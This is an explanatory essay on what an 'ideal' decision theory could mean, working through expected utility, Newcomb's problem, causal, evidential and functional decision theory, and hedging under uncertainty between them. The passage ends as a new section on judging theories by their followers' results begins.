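# Ideal decision theory and what it would be ideal for

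## What a decision theory is and what could make one ideal

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act on the result, usually a person but sometimes a company, a government or a computer program. Economists, statisticians, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists all work in the field. An individual decision theory is a general account of which option is best, given what an agent believes and wants. There are several competing accounts, and their advocates often argue as if one of them had to be right.

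Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, questioned that assumption in 2018. He listed the idea of an "ideal" decision theory among the signs of an outlook he called realism about rationality, by analogy with moral realism (the view that there are moral facts). He also listed the beliefs that some simple and powerful framework describes intelligence in general, that there is one objectively right degree of confidence in a claim given a body of evidence, and that contradictory preferences are a serious fault even when they do no visible harm. Ngo was describing a mindset he met among colleagues and did not share, and he admitted that he was explaining his doubt more than defending it.

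Ngo's explanation relies on two scientific concepts, momentum and evolutionary fitness. In classical mechanics, momentum is mass multiplied by velocity. The formula is exact, it applies to planets as well as billiard balls, and physicists can prove things with it. Evolutionary fitness is just as real and just as useful, since little in biology makes sense without it, but no biologist can write a short equation that derives an organism's fitness from simpler traits. Ngo thought biology would not close this gap, because an organism's fitness depends on nearly everything about its body, genes and surroundings, and a full account of its fitness would amount to a full account of all three. Realists about rationality expect good reasoning to resemble momentum, but Ngo expected it to resemble fitness, largely because the intelligence of humans, animals and neural networks looks so messy.

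Some of his readers objected to the comparison itself. Population geneticists do treat fitness mathematically: they define it by an organism's expected number of descendants and build models on that definition. The objection is fair, and it shows that Ngo's contrast runs two matters together. A quantity can have a short, exact definition while its value in a particular case defies any short calculation. Decision theory may turn out to be like that, with a rule that fits on one line and an application that nobody can carry out. (Ngo himself later moved the disagreement to a different place, the question of how much the limit of very high intelligence reveals about the AI systems that people worry about.)

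### Options, outcomes and expected utility

The rule is that an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility. In an example from Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory* (2014), a traveller has an appointment and can either walk or take a bus. These are her options, the actions she can either perform or not perform. The states of the world are the features of her surroundings that affect the result, in this case whether traffic is heavy or light. An option and a state together produce an outcome, such as arriving late and having to pay for a ticket. Her credences are her degrees of confidence in the states, on a scale from 0 to 1, and her utility function assigns each outcome a number for how strongly she prefers it.

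| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | Late, pays for a ticket (−2) | Early, pays for a ticket (1) |
| Walk | A little late, no ticket (−1) | A little late, no ticket (−1) |

The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the traveller thinks heavy and light traffic equally likely. Then:

Bus: (0.5 × −2) + (0.5 × 1) = −0.5

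Walk: (0.5 × −1) + (0.5 × −1) = −1

She should take the bus, but the answer depends on her credences. If *p* is her credence in heavy traffic, the utilities in the table give the bus an expected utility of 1 − 3*p*. This is higher than the −1 for walking as long as *p* is below two-thirds. If *p* is above two-thirds, she should walk.

A 2013 online primer on decision theory by the pseudonymous crazy88 and a co-author illustrates the difference between utility and money with a choice between a certain million dollars and an even chance of three million. The gamble is worth more on average in dollars, $1.5 million against $1 million. But someone with no savings might assign a utility of 0 to getting nothing, 1,000 to one million and only 1,500 to three million. For that person the sure million has an expected utility of 1,000 and the gamble 750, so taking the million is reasonable. John von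 Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences among gambles are consistent in certain ways, those preferences determine its utilities, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

The rule takes the traveller's beliefs and desires as given and identifies what she should do in light of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls this a "minimal account of rationality", which leaves aside whether her desires are appropriate and her beliefs reasonable. A traveller who hoped to miss the appointment would put different numbers in the same table, and the rule would work equally well for her.

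All of this is normative decision theory, which concerns what an agent should choose. Descriptive decision theory aims to explain and predict what people do choose. It might include the finding, for example, that commuters avoid buses for weeks after one bad delay, whatever the odds. Prescriptive decision theory concerns how imperfect agents can do better by the normative standard. Crazy88 gives the example of sunk costs, where people persist with a failing project because of what they have already spent, although that money is gone whichever option they take. This is an error by the normative standard, psychologists have documented it, and one experiment suggests that basic training in microeconomics makes it less common. An "ideal" theory belongs primarily to the normative branch, and whether it is useful in the other two is a separate question.

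### Newcomb's problem

The traveller's table works because her choice doesn't affect the traffic. The same method can go badly wrong when the states depend on the choice. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that either way she has more fun if she does not study, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to ignore the effect of studying on her chance of passing. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not, and the utilities are 1 for studying and passing, −8 for studying and failing, 5 for passing without study and −2 for failing without it. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of −0.6.

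So the probabilities have to reflect some connection between the act and the state. In the exam example, studying both causes passing and is evidence of passing. Decision theorists disagree about what to do when an act is evidence of a state it doesn't cause. Their debate has mostly been about a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

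*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque. The agent may take box B alone or take both. Before the agent arrived, a predictor forecast the agent's choice. Her past predictions of such choices were right 99% of the time. She put $1,000,000 in box B if she forecast that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if she forecast that the agent would take both. She has since left, and nothing the agent does can change what is in box B.

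| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars, and let the agent be 99% confident that the forecast matches the choice, whichever choice it is. Evidential decision theory (EDT) weighs each outcome by its probability given the act:

One box: (0.99 × $1,000,000) + (0.01 × $0) = $990,000

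Two boxes: (0.01 × $1,001,000) + (0.99 × $1,000) = $11,000

EDT favors taking one box by a wide margin. With these payoffs, an EDT agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, barely better than chance.

Causal decision theory (CDT) starts from the fact that the agent's hand has no influence on the contents of the box. Call the probability that the million is there *q*. Since the act cannot change it, *q* has to be the same in both calculations:

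One box: *q* × $1,000,000

Two boxes: (*q* × $1,001,000) + ((1 − *q*) × $1,000) = (*q* × $1,000,000) + $1,000

Taking both boxes is better by exactly $1,000, whatever *q* may be. Decision theorists say that it dominates taking one.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a friend who helped to fill the boxes and who will signal which choice would leave the agent richer. She will signal "both" whether box B is empty or full, so the agent knows her advice before she gives it. An agent who takes one box goes against what a trustworthy and fully informed friend would recommend. But nearly everyone who took one box went home with a million, while nearly everyone who took two went home with a thousand. Philosophers have argued about the problem for more than fifty years without settling it. The puzzle bears on the idea of an ideal theory because nobody in the dispute has made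 an arithmetical mistake, so more careful calculation will not produce agreement.

### What the rival theories evaluate

CDT, EDT and the rival theory that Yudkowsky and Soares propose are all theories of expected utility. In each, an action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the outcome would come about if the agent took that action. The theories differ on how to interpret "if the agent took that action".

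For each act, an agent using EDT considers what it should expect to happen if it learned that it had performed that act. It then picks the act with the best expected outcome. Correlations between acts and outcomes count in full, whether or not the acts cause the outcomes.

Under CDT, an agent evaluates each act by what it would cause. The agent imagines the act and its effects changing while the rest of the world stays fixed, including any predictions already made.

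Functional decision theory (FDT) treats an agent's way of turning beliefs and goals into choices as a mathematical function. Under FDT, the agent should ask which output of that function, rather than which individual act, would lead to the best results, taking into account everything that runs or predicts the function. Benjamin Levinstein and Soares presented the theory to academic philosophers in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020).

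FDT is illustrated with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work and one shows 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, the other will too. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent corresponds to the distant calculator. An FDT agent therefore treats the prediction as varying with its choice, calculates the same expected payoffs as an EDT agent ($990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two), and takes one box.

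A second puzzle, the smoking lesion, separates these two theories. In it, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and, nearly always, a fatal cancer. An agent who follows plain EDT gives up smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does, because the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning and does not depend on what that reasoning concludes.

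An updateless agent chooses the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in, rather than the act that looks best given everything it now knows. A policy is a complete plan of what to do for each thing the agent might observe. The agent then carries out the part of the policy that applies to its situation. The programmer Wei Dai set out an updateless decision theory in 2009, and the preprint of *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents FDT as a generalization of it.

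A version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows why it matters when an agent evaluates its options. The predictor now fills box B only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. A CDT or EDT agent that sees two full boxes takes both, since it can already see the million and taking the other box adds $1,000. An updateless agent compares policies from the standpoint it had before seeing the boxes. Assume that it would always take the $1,000 if box B were empty, and that the predictor is again right 99% of the time. A policy of leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are full is worth (0.99 × $1,000,000) + (0.01 × $1,000), or $990,010. A policy of taking everything is worth (0.01 × $1,001,000) + (0.99 × $1,000), or $11,000. So the updateless agent leaves the $1,000 even when it can see that both boxes are full. Some philosophers consider this a major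 success for the theory, while others think it refutes the theory.

None of these theories is yet as exact as the formula for momentum. CDT has several versions, which agree in ordinary cases but can diverge in strange ones. FDT is less exact still, because its agents must work out what would follow if a function gave an output that it logically cannot give. This is like asking what would follow if 6,288 plus 1,048 equaled 7,337 instead of 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT. They consider the problem technical rather than philosophical, and they may be right, but for now FDT's verdicts in the standard puzzles rest on an informal sense of which things in the world depend on the agent's reasoning.

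### Standards and procedures

Each of these names can refer either to a claim about which choices are rational or to a procedure for making choices. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, distinguishes the two senses of CDT by calling them R_CDT and P_CDT. R_CDT is the claim that a choice is rational only if, of all the options open to the agent, it is the one expected to bring about the most value. Philosophers call this kind of claim a criterion of rightness, and "standard of right choice" means the same. P_CDT is a decision procedure, meaning a process or algorithm an agent uses to make choices, and it outputs only choices that R_CDT counts as rational. The same distinction applies to every other decision theory.

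Someone who accepts R_CDT need not want to run P_CDT, as Newcomb's problem shows. Suppose she learns today that the predictor will examine her next week, and she can train herself into a firm disposition to take one box. Because the training comes before the forecast, it can influence the forecast and raise the chance of a full box from 1% to 99%. Counting only causal effects, her expected gain from the training is $979,000, after subtracting the extra $1,000 she gives up. The training is therefore rational by R_CDT, but taking only one box the following week is still a mistake by R_CDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that a causal decision theorist can hold that it is rational to cultivate the disposition and irrational to perform the resulting act. These judgments are consistent because the training and the act are different choices, made at different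 times and with different effects.

Garfinkel's impression was that philosophers usually use "CDT" to mean the standard, while people in AI safety usually use it to mean the procedure. If so, some of their disagreements arise only because they use the term differently. A philosopher who says that two-boxing is rational and an engineer who says that nobody should build a two-boxing machine can both be correct.

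The literature does not always distinguish the two. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that their equation for EDT can serve as a constraint on how an agent assigns probabilities, as advice on how to model the world, or as an algorithm that a person or machine could follow step by step. They present FDT both as a procedure that agents run and as a theory of normative rationality. As a theory of rationality, FDT conflicts with R_CDT because they give opposite verdicts on the same act at the same moment, and no choice of procedure can resolve that conflict.

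### Four meanings of "ideal"

With these distinctions in hand, it is possible to say what someone might mean by calling a decision theory ideal.

In one sense, an ideal decision theory describes what an agent would choose if it had unlimited computing power and perfect memory and never made logical errors. Crazy88 and their co-author define normative decision theory this way. This idealization helps separate errors caused by haste or fatigue from disagreements of principle, but it doesn't resolve those disagreements. A CDT agent and an EDT agent with infinite computing power would still choose differently in Newcomb's problem. It is also not obvious that a limited agent should copy an unlimited one. Bradley points out that no real agent can list every feature relevant to a decision, and that an agent has to trade the quality of its decisions against the effort of reaching them.

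"Ideal" can also mean correct. In this sense, the ideal theory is the standard that states which choices are in fact rational. It could be true even if it were hard to apply, or even if it implied that people should stop thinking about it, as R_CDT does for the woman who expects a visit from the predictor. This sense assumes that there are facts about which choices are rational, but someone who rejects that assumption can still use the word in its other senses.

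Researchers who think about advanced AI often treat an ideal decision theory as a specification. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) calls for a precisely defined process that takes a description of an environment and an agent within it and returns the best action available to that agent. No machine could run this process, but it would define exactly what practical methods are supposed to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein argue that people who cannot state what the best decision is in theory are probably not ready to build systems that look for it in practice. They say that the specification does not exist yet. If an agent and its surroundings are deterministic, the agent will do exactly one thing, and the process would have to determine what "would have happened" if the agent had done something else. They think that neither EDT nor CDT does this correctly.

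In the most modest sense, an ideal decision theory is the one that best achieves a stated goal. One fixes what counts as success, the range of situations and perhaps the machine that must do the reasoning, then asks which theory or program scores highest. Changing any of these can change the answer. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers come out $979,000 ahead if success means the average winnings of agents the predictor has examined, but two-boxers come out $1,000 ahead if it means getting the most out of the boxes as they stand when the agent walks in. Such a ranking requires only a measure of success, not any fact about how agents ought to choose.

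## The view that one standard of rational choice is correct

Most academic decision theorists take "ideal" to mean correct. They see CDT and EDT as rival claims about which choices are rational. These claims conflict in Newcomb's problem, so at most one is true, and both may be false. On this view, the correct standard doesn't depend on who is choosing or what anyone hopes to use the theory for.

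People who hold this view do not expect the rational choice to always pay best. In a commentary on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz says that taking both boxes is the rational choice, though he grants that people who take one usually end up richer. His position is the more common one. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues note in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021) that CDT has more adherents than EDT, and they assume that most decision theorists would take both boxes.

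### The arguments for the two standards

The main argument for taking both boxes has three premises:

1. The contents of box B are already settled, and nothing the agent does now has any causal influence on them.
2. Whatever box B contains, taking both boxes would leave the agent $1,000 richer than taking one.
3. If one option would turn out better than another in every possible state of the world, and the agent's choice has no causal influence on which state is the actual one, she should prefer that option.
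4. So she should take both boxes.

Evidentialists accept the facts about the boxes but reject the dominance principle in premise 3. They think dominance reasoning is safe only when the agent should assign each state the same probability whichever act she supposes she will perform. In Newcomb's problem, these probabilities differ greatly depending on the act.

The philosopher Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, describes an argument from Nozick like the one about the well-informed friend, except that the adviser is the agent herself, as she would be if she knew what was in box B. That better-informed self would take both boxes whatever was in it, and it seems reasonable to defer to her.

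The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave CDT its simplest exact form in 1978. Write *V*(*O*) for the value of an outcome *O*, and *P* for the agent's credences. The expected utility of an act *A* is then a sum over the possible outcomes:

EDT: *U*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*O* given *A*) × *V*(*O*)

CDT: *U*(*A*) = Σ *P*(if *A* were done, *O* would result) × *V*(*O*)

The clause in the CDT formula is a counterfactual conditional, a claim about what would happen if something were the case. Causal theorists usually evaluate it by holding the past fixed until just before the act. So if box B is full, it would be full whichever option the agent took. Gibbard and Harper's formula works only if each act would have one definite outcome. David Lewis (1981) and James Joyce (1999) devised versions that don't need this assumption, though Kment notes that they agree with the simple formula whenever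 the assumption holds.

The case for EDT, which Richard Jeffrey developed and Arif Ahmed is the best-known recent defender of, can also be put as an argument about the boxes:

1. The worth of an option is the average value of the outcomes it may lead to, weighted by how likely each outcome is on the supposition that the agent takes it.
2. To suppose that she takes an option is to add it to what she believes, so the right weights are her credences in the outcomes given that she takes it.
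3. Given that she takes one box, the million is 99% likely to be there. Given that she takes two, it is 1% likely.
4. So she should take one box.

Causal theorists reject premise 2. They agree that the agent should weigh outcomes on the supposition that she performs an act, but they think she should suppose the act as a change in the world that leaves in place everything it does not cause. This dispute is narrower than the disagreement over Newcomb's problem suggests. According to MacAskill and colleagues, Joyce concedes that Jeffrey was right about how an agent values things, and argues that causal expected utility is the same kind of value assessed under a causal supposition.

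Neither premise is likely to persuade someone who doubts it, so philosophers test the theories on cases. The smoking lesion counts against EDT, since giving up a harmless pleasure doesn't remove a lesion. Ahmed has constructed cases that count against CDT. In one, the agent is certain of determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together determine everything that happens. She can raise her arm or keep it down, and each act is a bet on whether yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, guarantees that she keeps it down.

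| | The past and the laws guarantee that her arm stays down | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise arm | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Keep arm down | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

She cannot affect the past or the laws, so under CDT the probability of the left-hand column, *q*, is the same for both acts. Raising her arm is worth 11*q* − 1 dollars and keeping it down is worth 11*q* − 10, so raising it is better by $9 whatever *q* is. But she is certain that if she raises her arm, nothing guaranteed that it would stay down. So she is certain that she would lose $1 by raising it and win $1 by keeping it down. Ahmed says she should keep it down, and Kment agrees. Raising it is like betting that she is not making that bet. The example is awkward for causal theorists because it meets every condition of their dominance principle.

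In Ahmed's other case, which involves no money, an agent is nearly sure that a certain deterministic principle is a law of nature. She must either assert or deny it, and she cares only about saying something true. Suppose the principle holds and she asserts it. On the usual account of counterfactuals, if she had denied it, the past would have been the same, which is possible only if the principle had failed somewhere. Her denial would then have been true as well. So whenever an assertion of the principle would be true, a denial would be too, and CDT never ranks the assertion higher, however strong her evidence for the principle is.

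Joyce has defended CDT's advice in a version of the arm case where the agent is very confident of determinism but not certain. He argues that if determinism holds, she has no real choice to make, so she should deliberate as if it does not hold, and then raising her arm is right. Kment replies with a different bet. An agent who is almost sure of determinism can bet on it, winning $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false, or bet against it, losing $1,000,000 if it is true and winning $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, she should ignore the possibility of determinism and bet against it to win $1. It is hard to believe that a correct standard of rationality requires this.

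### Kment's weighted theory

Kment concludes that CDT and EDT are each right under a different condition. In his view, an agent should hold fixed all the facts that her decision does not causally affect, which normally include the whole past and the laws of nature. She should then evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. If she thinks the facts leave her choice open, this assumption adds nothing, and her calculation is the same as CDT's. If she thinks they settle her choice, then assuming that they permit her to take one box amounts to assuming that she will take one box, and her calculation is the same as EDT's.

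An agent who is unsure whether the facts settle her choice takes a weighted average:

*U*(*A*) = *d* × (evidential expected utility of *A*, if the facts settle her choice) + (1 − *d*) × (causal expected utility of *A*, if they do not)

Here *d* is her credence that the unaffected facts settle whether she does *A*, assuming they permit her to do it. The weights come from her beliefs about the world, not from her credences in CDT and EDT. Kment's formula is a third candidate for the one correct standard, and if it is right, CDT and EDT are both false.

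Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem thinks it equally likely that box B is full or empty. If she is certain that her choice is open, taking one box is worth $500,000 to her and taking both is worth $501,000. If she is certain that her choice is settled, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. When *d* is the same for both options, taking one box is worth more if *d* exceeds about 0.1%. So at these stakes, Kment's theory supports taking both boxes only for agents who are almost certain that the past leaves their choice open.

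This produces a strange jump in the value of an agent's options. As she goes from believing that the past makes one of her acts 99% likely to 99.9% and then 99.99%, her two options remain worth $500,000 and $501,000. When she becomes certain that the past settles her act, they change at once to $990,000 and $11,000. Critics find it implausible that such a small change in belief should matter so much. Kment answers that the relevant credences do change abruptly. As long as she thinks there is any chance that she will take one box, the assumption that one-boxing is possible gives her no information about the prediction, but once she believes that her act is settled, it gives her a great deal. This explains the jump, but it won't satisfy a critic who sees the jump as a reason to reject the assumption that produces it.

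### An offer that costs causal theorists money

The arm-raising bet relies on determinism, but Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, devised a test that needs only a moderately good forecaster. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller forecast what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy.

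| The seller's forecast | In box 1 | In box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | $0 | $3 |
| He buys box 2 | $3 | $0 |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

Her forecasts are right 75% of the time, and the buyer knows it. A box that someone buys therefore contains $3 only a quarter of the time. It holds 75 cents on average, which is 25 cents less than the buyer paid, so an EDT agent declines to buy.

A CDT agent buys a box. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be his credences that the seller expected him to buy box 1, box 2 or neither. These add up to 1. His credence that box 1 is full is *p*₀ + *p*₂, and his credence that box 2 is full is *p*₀ + *p*₁. These two credences sum to 1 + *p*₀, which is at least 1, so he must consider at least one of the boxes at least 50% likely to be full. Under CDT, he values that box at $1.50 or more, because his purchase cannot change what is inside. He therefore expects a net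 gain of at least 50 cents from buying it for $1. Once he has paid, though, he treats his purchase as evidence, concludes that the box is probably empty, and regrets buying it.

Newcomb's problem has no equivalent of walking away. A two-boxer can say that the million was never available to her, and that she did the best she could with the boxes in front of her. The buyer here could have walked away at no cost, but he chose to pay, even though he knew beforehand that people who reason as he does lose money on this deal.

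Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies a causal theorist might make. One is that nobody could predict a CDT agent well enough, but the seller needs only a slight edge. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT agent still values at least one box at $1.05 or more, while the average buyer receives 94.5 cents for his dollar. People are at least this predictable even when they are trying not to be. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million.

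The buyer could toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller cannot foresee the toss, he finds $3 half the time and makes money on average. Ordinary CDT doesn't require him to toss a coin, though, because a CDT agent never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of the options it chooses between. If the seller can see him take out a coin, she can also discourage tossing by emptying both boxes when he does. Tossing the coin then causes a loss, so CDT recommends against it.

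A causal theorist might say instead that the case is too artificial to count as evidence. That is hard to maintain if her own main evidence is Newcomb's problem, which has the same elements. Or she might accept the loss and say that the buyer is right to buy, because at least one box certainly contains money, but unlucky to have been predictable.

The most promising reply is to revise CDT. Some causal theorists require a choice to be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent is confident of making it, but no choice in this case is ratifiable. A buyer who is confident that he will take box 1 should prefer box 2, and vice versa, while someone who is confident that he will walk away should think both boxes are probably full and buy one. A different revision lets the buyer hold several sets of credences at once, some on which box 1 is probably empty and others on which box 2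 is. He judges each option by the credences that are worst for it, and so declines to buy. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is better by $1,000 on every set of credences.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the case "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT". If the case refutes anything, it refutes the orthodox instruction to settle on a single credence for each state and maximize causal expected utility with it. It does not count against the dominance principle, because neither box dominates keeping the dollar. A causal theorist can therefore give up the instruction and keep her argument about Newcomb's problem, but she then needs a rule to replace it, and causal theorists have not agreed on one.

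### Self-effacement

Before the predictor's visit, CDT recommends training oneself to take one box. This makes it a self-effacing theory, one that sometimes recommends that agents stop following it. Critics have taken this as a sign that CDT is false, arguing that the true theory of rationality would not recommend becoming irrational by its own standard.

Derek Parfit answered this kind of objection in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His example was the self-interest theory, on which each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for herself. Parfit accepted that a person might do better for herself by believing some other theory, and that under the self-interest theory she would then have most reason to acquire that belief. He denied that this made the theory false, because whether people benefit from believing a theory is a separate question from whether it is true. He borrowed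 a story from the economist Thomas Schelling in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, even though what he does under its influence is not.

The same reasoning defends CDT, on which the training can be rational even though the later act is not. Evidentialists cannot object to this, because in the version with transparent boxes, an EDT agent will pay beforehand to commit herself to leaving the $1,000 that she will want to take once she has seen inside.

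Oesterheld and Conitzer extend their offer in a way that Parfit's reply doesn't fully answer. On Sunday the seller makes her forecast. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale of the boxes if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He cannot commit on Monday to refusing the boxes. He knows that on Tuesday he will follow CDT and buy one, and on Monday he expects that purchase to lose him 25 cents, as any onlooker would. So under CDT he should pay the 20 cents. He is then certain to lose money, although he could have kept all of it by refusing both offers.

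In Newcomb's problem, CDT treats the training and the choice differently because the predictor makes her forecast between them, which ends the agent's influence over the box. In the buyer's case, the forecast is in the past on both Monday and Tuesday, and he learns nothing new about the boxes in between. He values the same purchase at a loss of 25 cents on Monday and a gain of at least 50 cents on Tuesday, solely because on Monday he is predicting whether he will make it and on Tuesday he is deciding whether to. A causal theorist can insist that this is the right way to treat one's own choices. Parfit's point shows that a true theory may recommend its own abandonment, but it gives no reason to think that a true theory would assign the same purchase these two values.

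### Having a credence in a decision theory

Someone can believe that one standard is correct without being sure which one it is. If CDT makes a claim that is either true or false, she can have a degree of confidence in it, just as the traveller has a degree of confidence that traffic will be heavy. If her credence is 0.8 in CDT and 0.2 in EDT, she thinks CDT is four times as likely as EDT to be the correct standard. Since able philosophers have disagreed for decades, being certain of either theory seems rash.

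In *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, William MacAskill (2016) argued that such doubts should affect what people do. He proposed that an agent should treat uncertainty between decision theories as she treats other uncertainty, by taking an average. For each option, she takes its choiceworthiness according to each theory, meaning the expected utility the theory assigns to it, and multiplies this by her credence in the theory. She then adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total.

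Let *c* be her credence in EDT and 1 − *c* her credence in CDT. In the standard Newcomb problem, EDT rates one box $979,000 higher and CDT rates two boxes $1,000 higher. She should take one box if

*c* × $979,000 > (1 − *c*) × $1,000

which holds whenever *c* is more than 1/980, or about 0.1%. Someone who is 99% sure that CDT is true should still take one box. Now let the predictor put only $2,000 in box B when she forecasts one-boxing. Given 99% accuracy, EDT rates one box at $1,980 and two at $1,020, a difference of $960, while the difference under CDT is still $1,000. The agent now needs a credence in EDT of about 51%.

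| Possible contents of box B | Advantage of one box under EDT | Advantage of two boxes under CDT | Credence in EDT needed for one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $979,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| $10,000 | $8,800 | $1,000 | 10% |
| $2,000 | $960 | $1,000 | 51% |

If people hedge in this way without noticing it, their reactions to Newcomb's problem are poor evidence about which theory is true. Someone may feel strongly that she should take one box when a million dollars is at stake and yet think EDT very probably false. MacAskill argued that this kind of uncertainty explains intuitions that appear to conflict across the standard cases, and that on balance it strengthens the case for CDT. MacAskill and colleagues report an experiment in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT, as the hedging explanation predicts, but other explanations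 fit the result too. Nozick, who noticed the same pattern in 1993, proposed that both principles have real authority and that the weights measure how much authority each has, rather than how confident anyone is that it is correct.

MacAskill and colleagues defend hedging with further examples. In one, box A holds $980,000 and box B may hold $1,000,000. If the predictor is 99% accurate, taking only box B and taking both boxes are each worth exactly $990,000 on EDT, while on CDT taking both is worth $980,000 more. On either theory, an agent who is 90% confident in EDT loses nothing by taking both, and she gains $980,000 if CDT is true. It seems obvious that she should take both. EDT alone cannot explain this, because it ranks the options equally.

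In another example, lives depend on the choice, and for $5 the agent can read a book from the distant future that proves which decision theory is correct. EDT and CDT both imply that she should save her $5, though EDT implies that she should take one box and CDT that she should take two. But an agent who is torn between the theories would be reckless not to buy the book, and neither theory can explain why.

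All of this assumes that a unit of value under EDT is worth the same as a unit under CDT. The equivalent assumption is notoriously hard to justify when people are uncertain between moral theories, because nobody knows how much happiness is equivalent to a broken promise. MacAskill and colleagues think decision theories are easier to compare. CDT and EDT both take the agent's utility function as given and differ only in which credences they combine it with. They also assign identical expected utilities whenever acts are correlated only with the things they cause, so these cases can be used to put the theories on a common scale. This is a good reason to use the same scale for both, though a critic could accept the shared utility function and still ask why differences in evidential and causal expected utility should carry equal weight in every case.

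### The evidentialist's wager and the regress

On the shared scale, a hedging agent who cares about others can favor taking one box even if they think EDT is probably wrong. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B contains ten doses if the predictor expected the agent to take only box B. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only box B is better by 8.8 lives under EDT, while taking both is better by one life under CDT. A hedging agent therefore needs a credence in EDT of only about 10% to take one box.

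But the universe is probably very large, and it may contain many people much like her who face a similar choice. Her taking one box is evidence that they do so too and that their boxes are full. Under EDT, all those additional lives count in favor of taking one box, but under CDT they don't, because she has no causal influence on anyone so far away. If a thousand agents, herself included, are certain to choose alike, the advantage of one box under EDT rises from 8.8 lives to 8,800, while the advantage of two boxes under CDT remains one life. A credence in EDT of a little over one in 10,000 is then enough to favor taking one box. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that an altruist who is uncertain between the theories should usually act as EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is far more likely to be true. They call this argument the evidentialist's wager and note that it works equally well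 for FDT, which is also sensitive to such correlations.

The wager concerns what to do while in doubt and does not show that EDT is true, so it is compatible with MacAskill's earlier argument for the causal side. Correlated agents can work against the agent as well as for her. MacAskill and colleagues imagine an evil twin who always makes the same choice as she does and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the good done by hers. Box A holds $10,000 for charity and box B may hold $20,000, and the twin's amounts are half as large. Without him, EDT favors taking one box by $9,600, but with him the margin falls to $4,800. CDT favors taking both boxes by $10,000 in either case. The wager therefore depends on there being many more distant agents whose success she would welcome than whose success she would regret.

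The most serious objection is that hedging leads to a regress. An agent who is uncertain between CDT and EDT needs a rule for acting on that uncertainty, which is a second-order decision theory. She might average the two theories causally, using her current credences in them. She might average them evidentially, taking into account the evidence her choice would give her about which theory is true. Or she might not average at all, and follow whichever theory she thinks most likely. If she should not be certain about CDT and EDT, she should not be certain about these rules either. She then needs a third-order theory to deal with that uncertainty, then a fourth-order theory, and so on.

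The regress is harmless if every rule that she takes seriously recommends the same act, because she can then perform it without appealing to a further rule. But the rule of following the most likely theory recommends taking two boxes to anyone who leans towards CDT, and the wager is meant for exactly those people. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that someone can solve it.

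They also raise a difficulty about the word "ought". Philosophers who discuss moral uncertainty can say that the true moral theory determines what a person morally ought to do, while her credences determine what it is rational for her to do. In general, this distinction cannot be used for uncertainty about decision theories, because CDT and EDT are already theories of what it is rational to do. If CDT is true, then taking both boxes is the rational choice, and an agent who hedges by taking one has chosen rationally in some other sense that still needs explaining. MacAskill and colleagues leave both problems open and defend only the claim that if an altruist ought to hedge, she should generally do what EDT recommends.

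## The view that the best theory is the one whose followers do best

Defenders of CDT have to accept that, in a world full of Newcomb problems, its followers end up far poorer than followers of EDT. Evidentialists ask, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" They assume that rationality is supposed to help people get what they want. If so, something is wrong with a theory whose followers predictably get less than other people in the same position.

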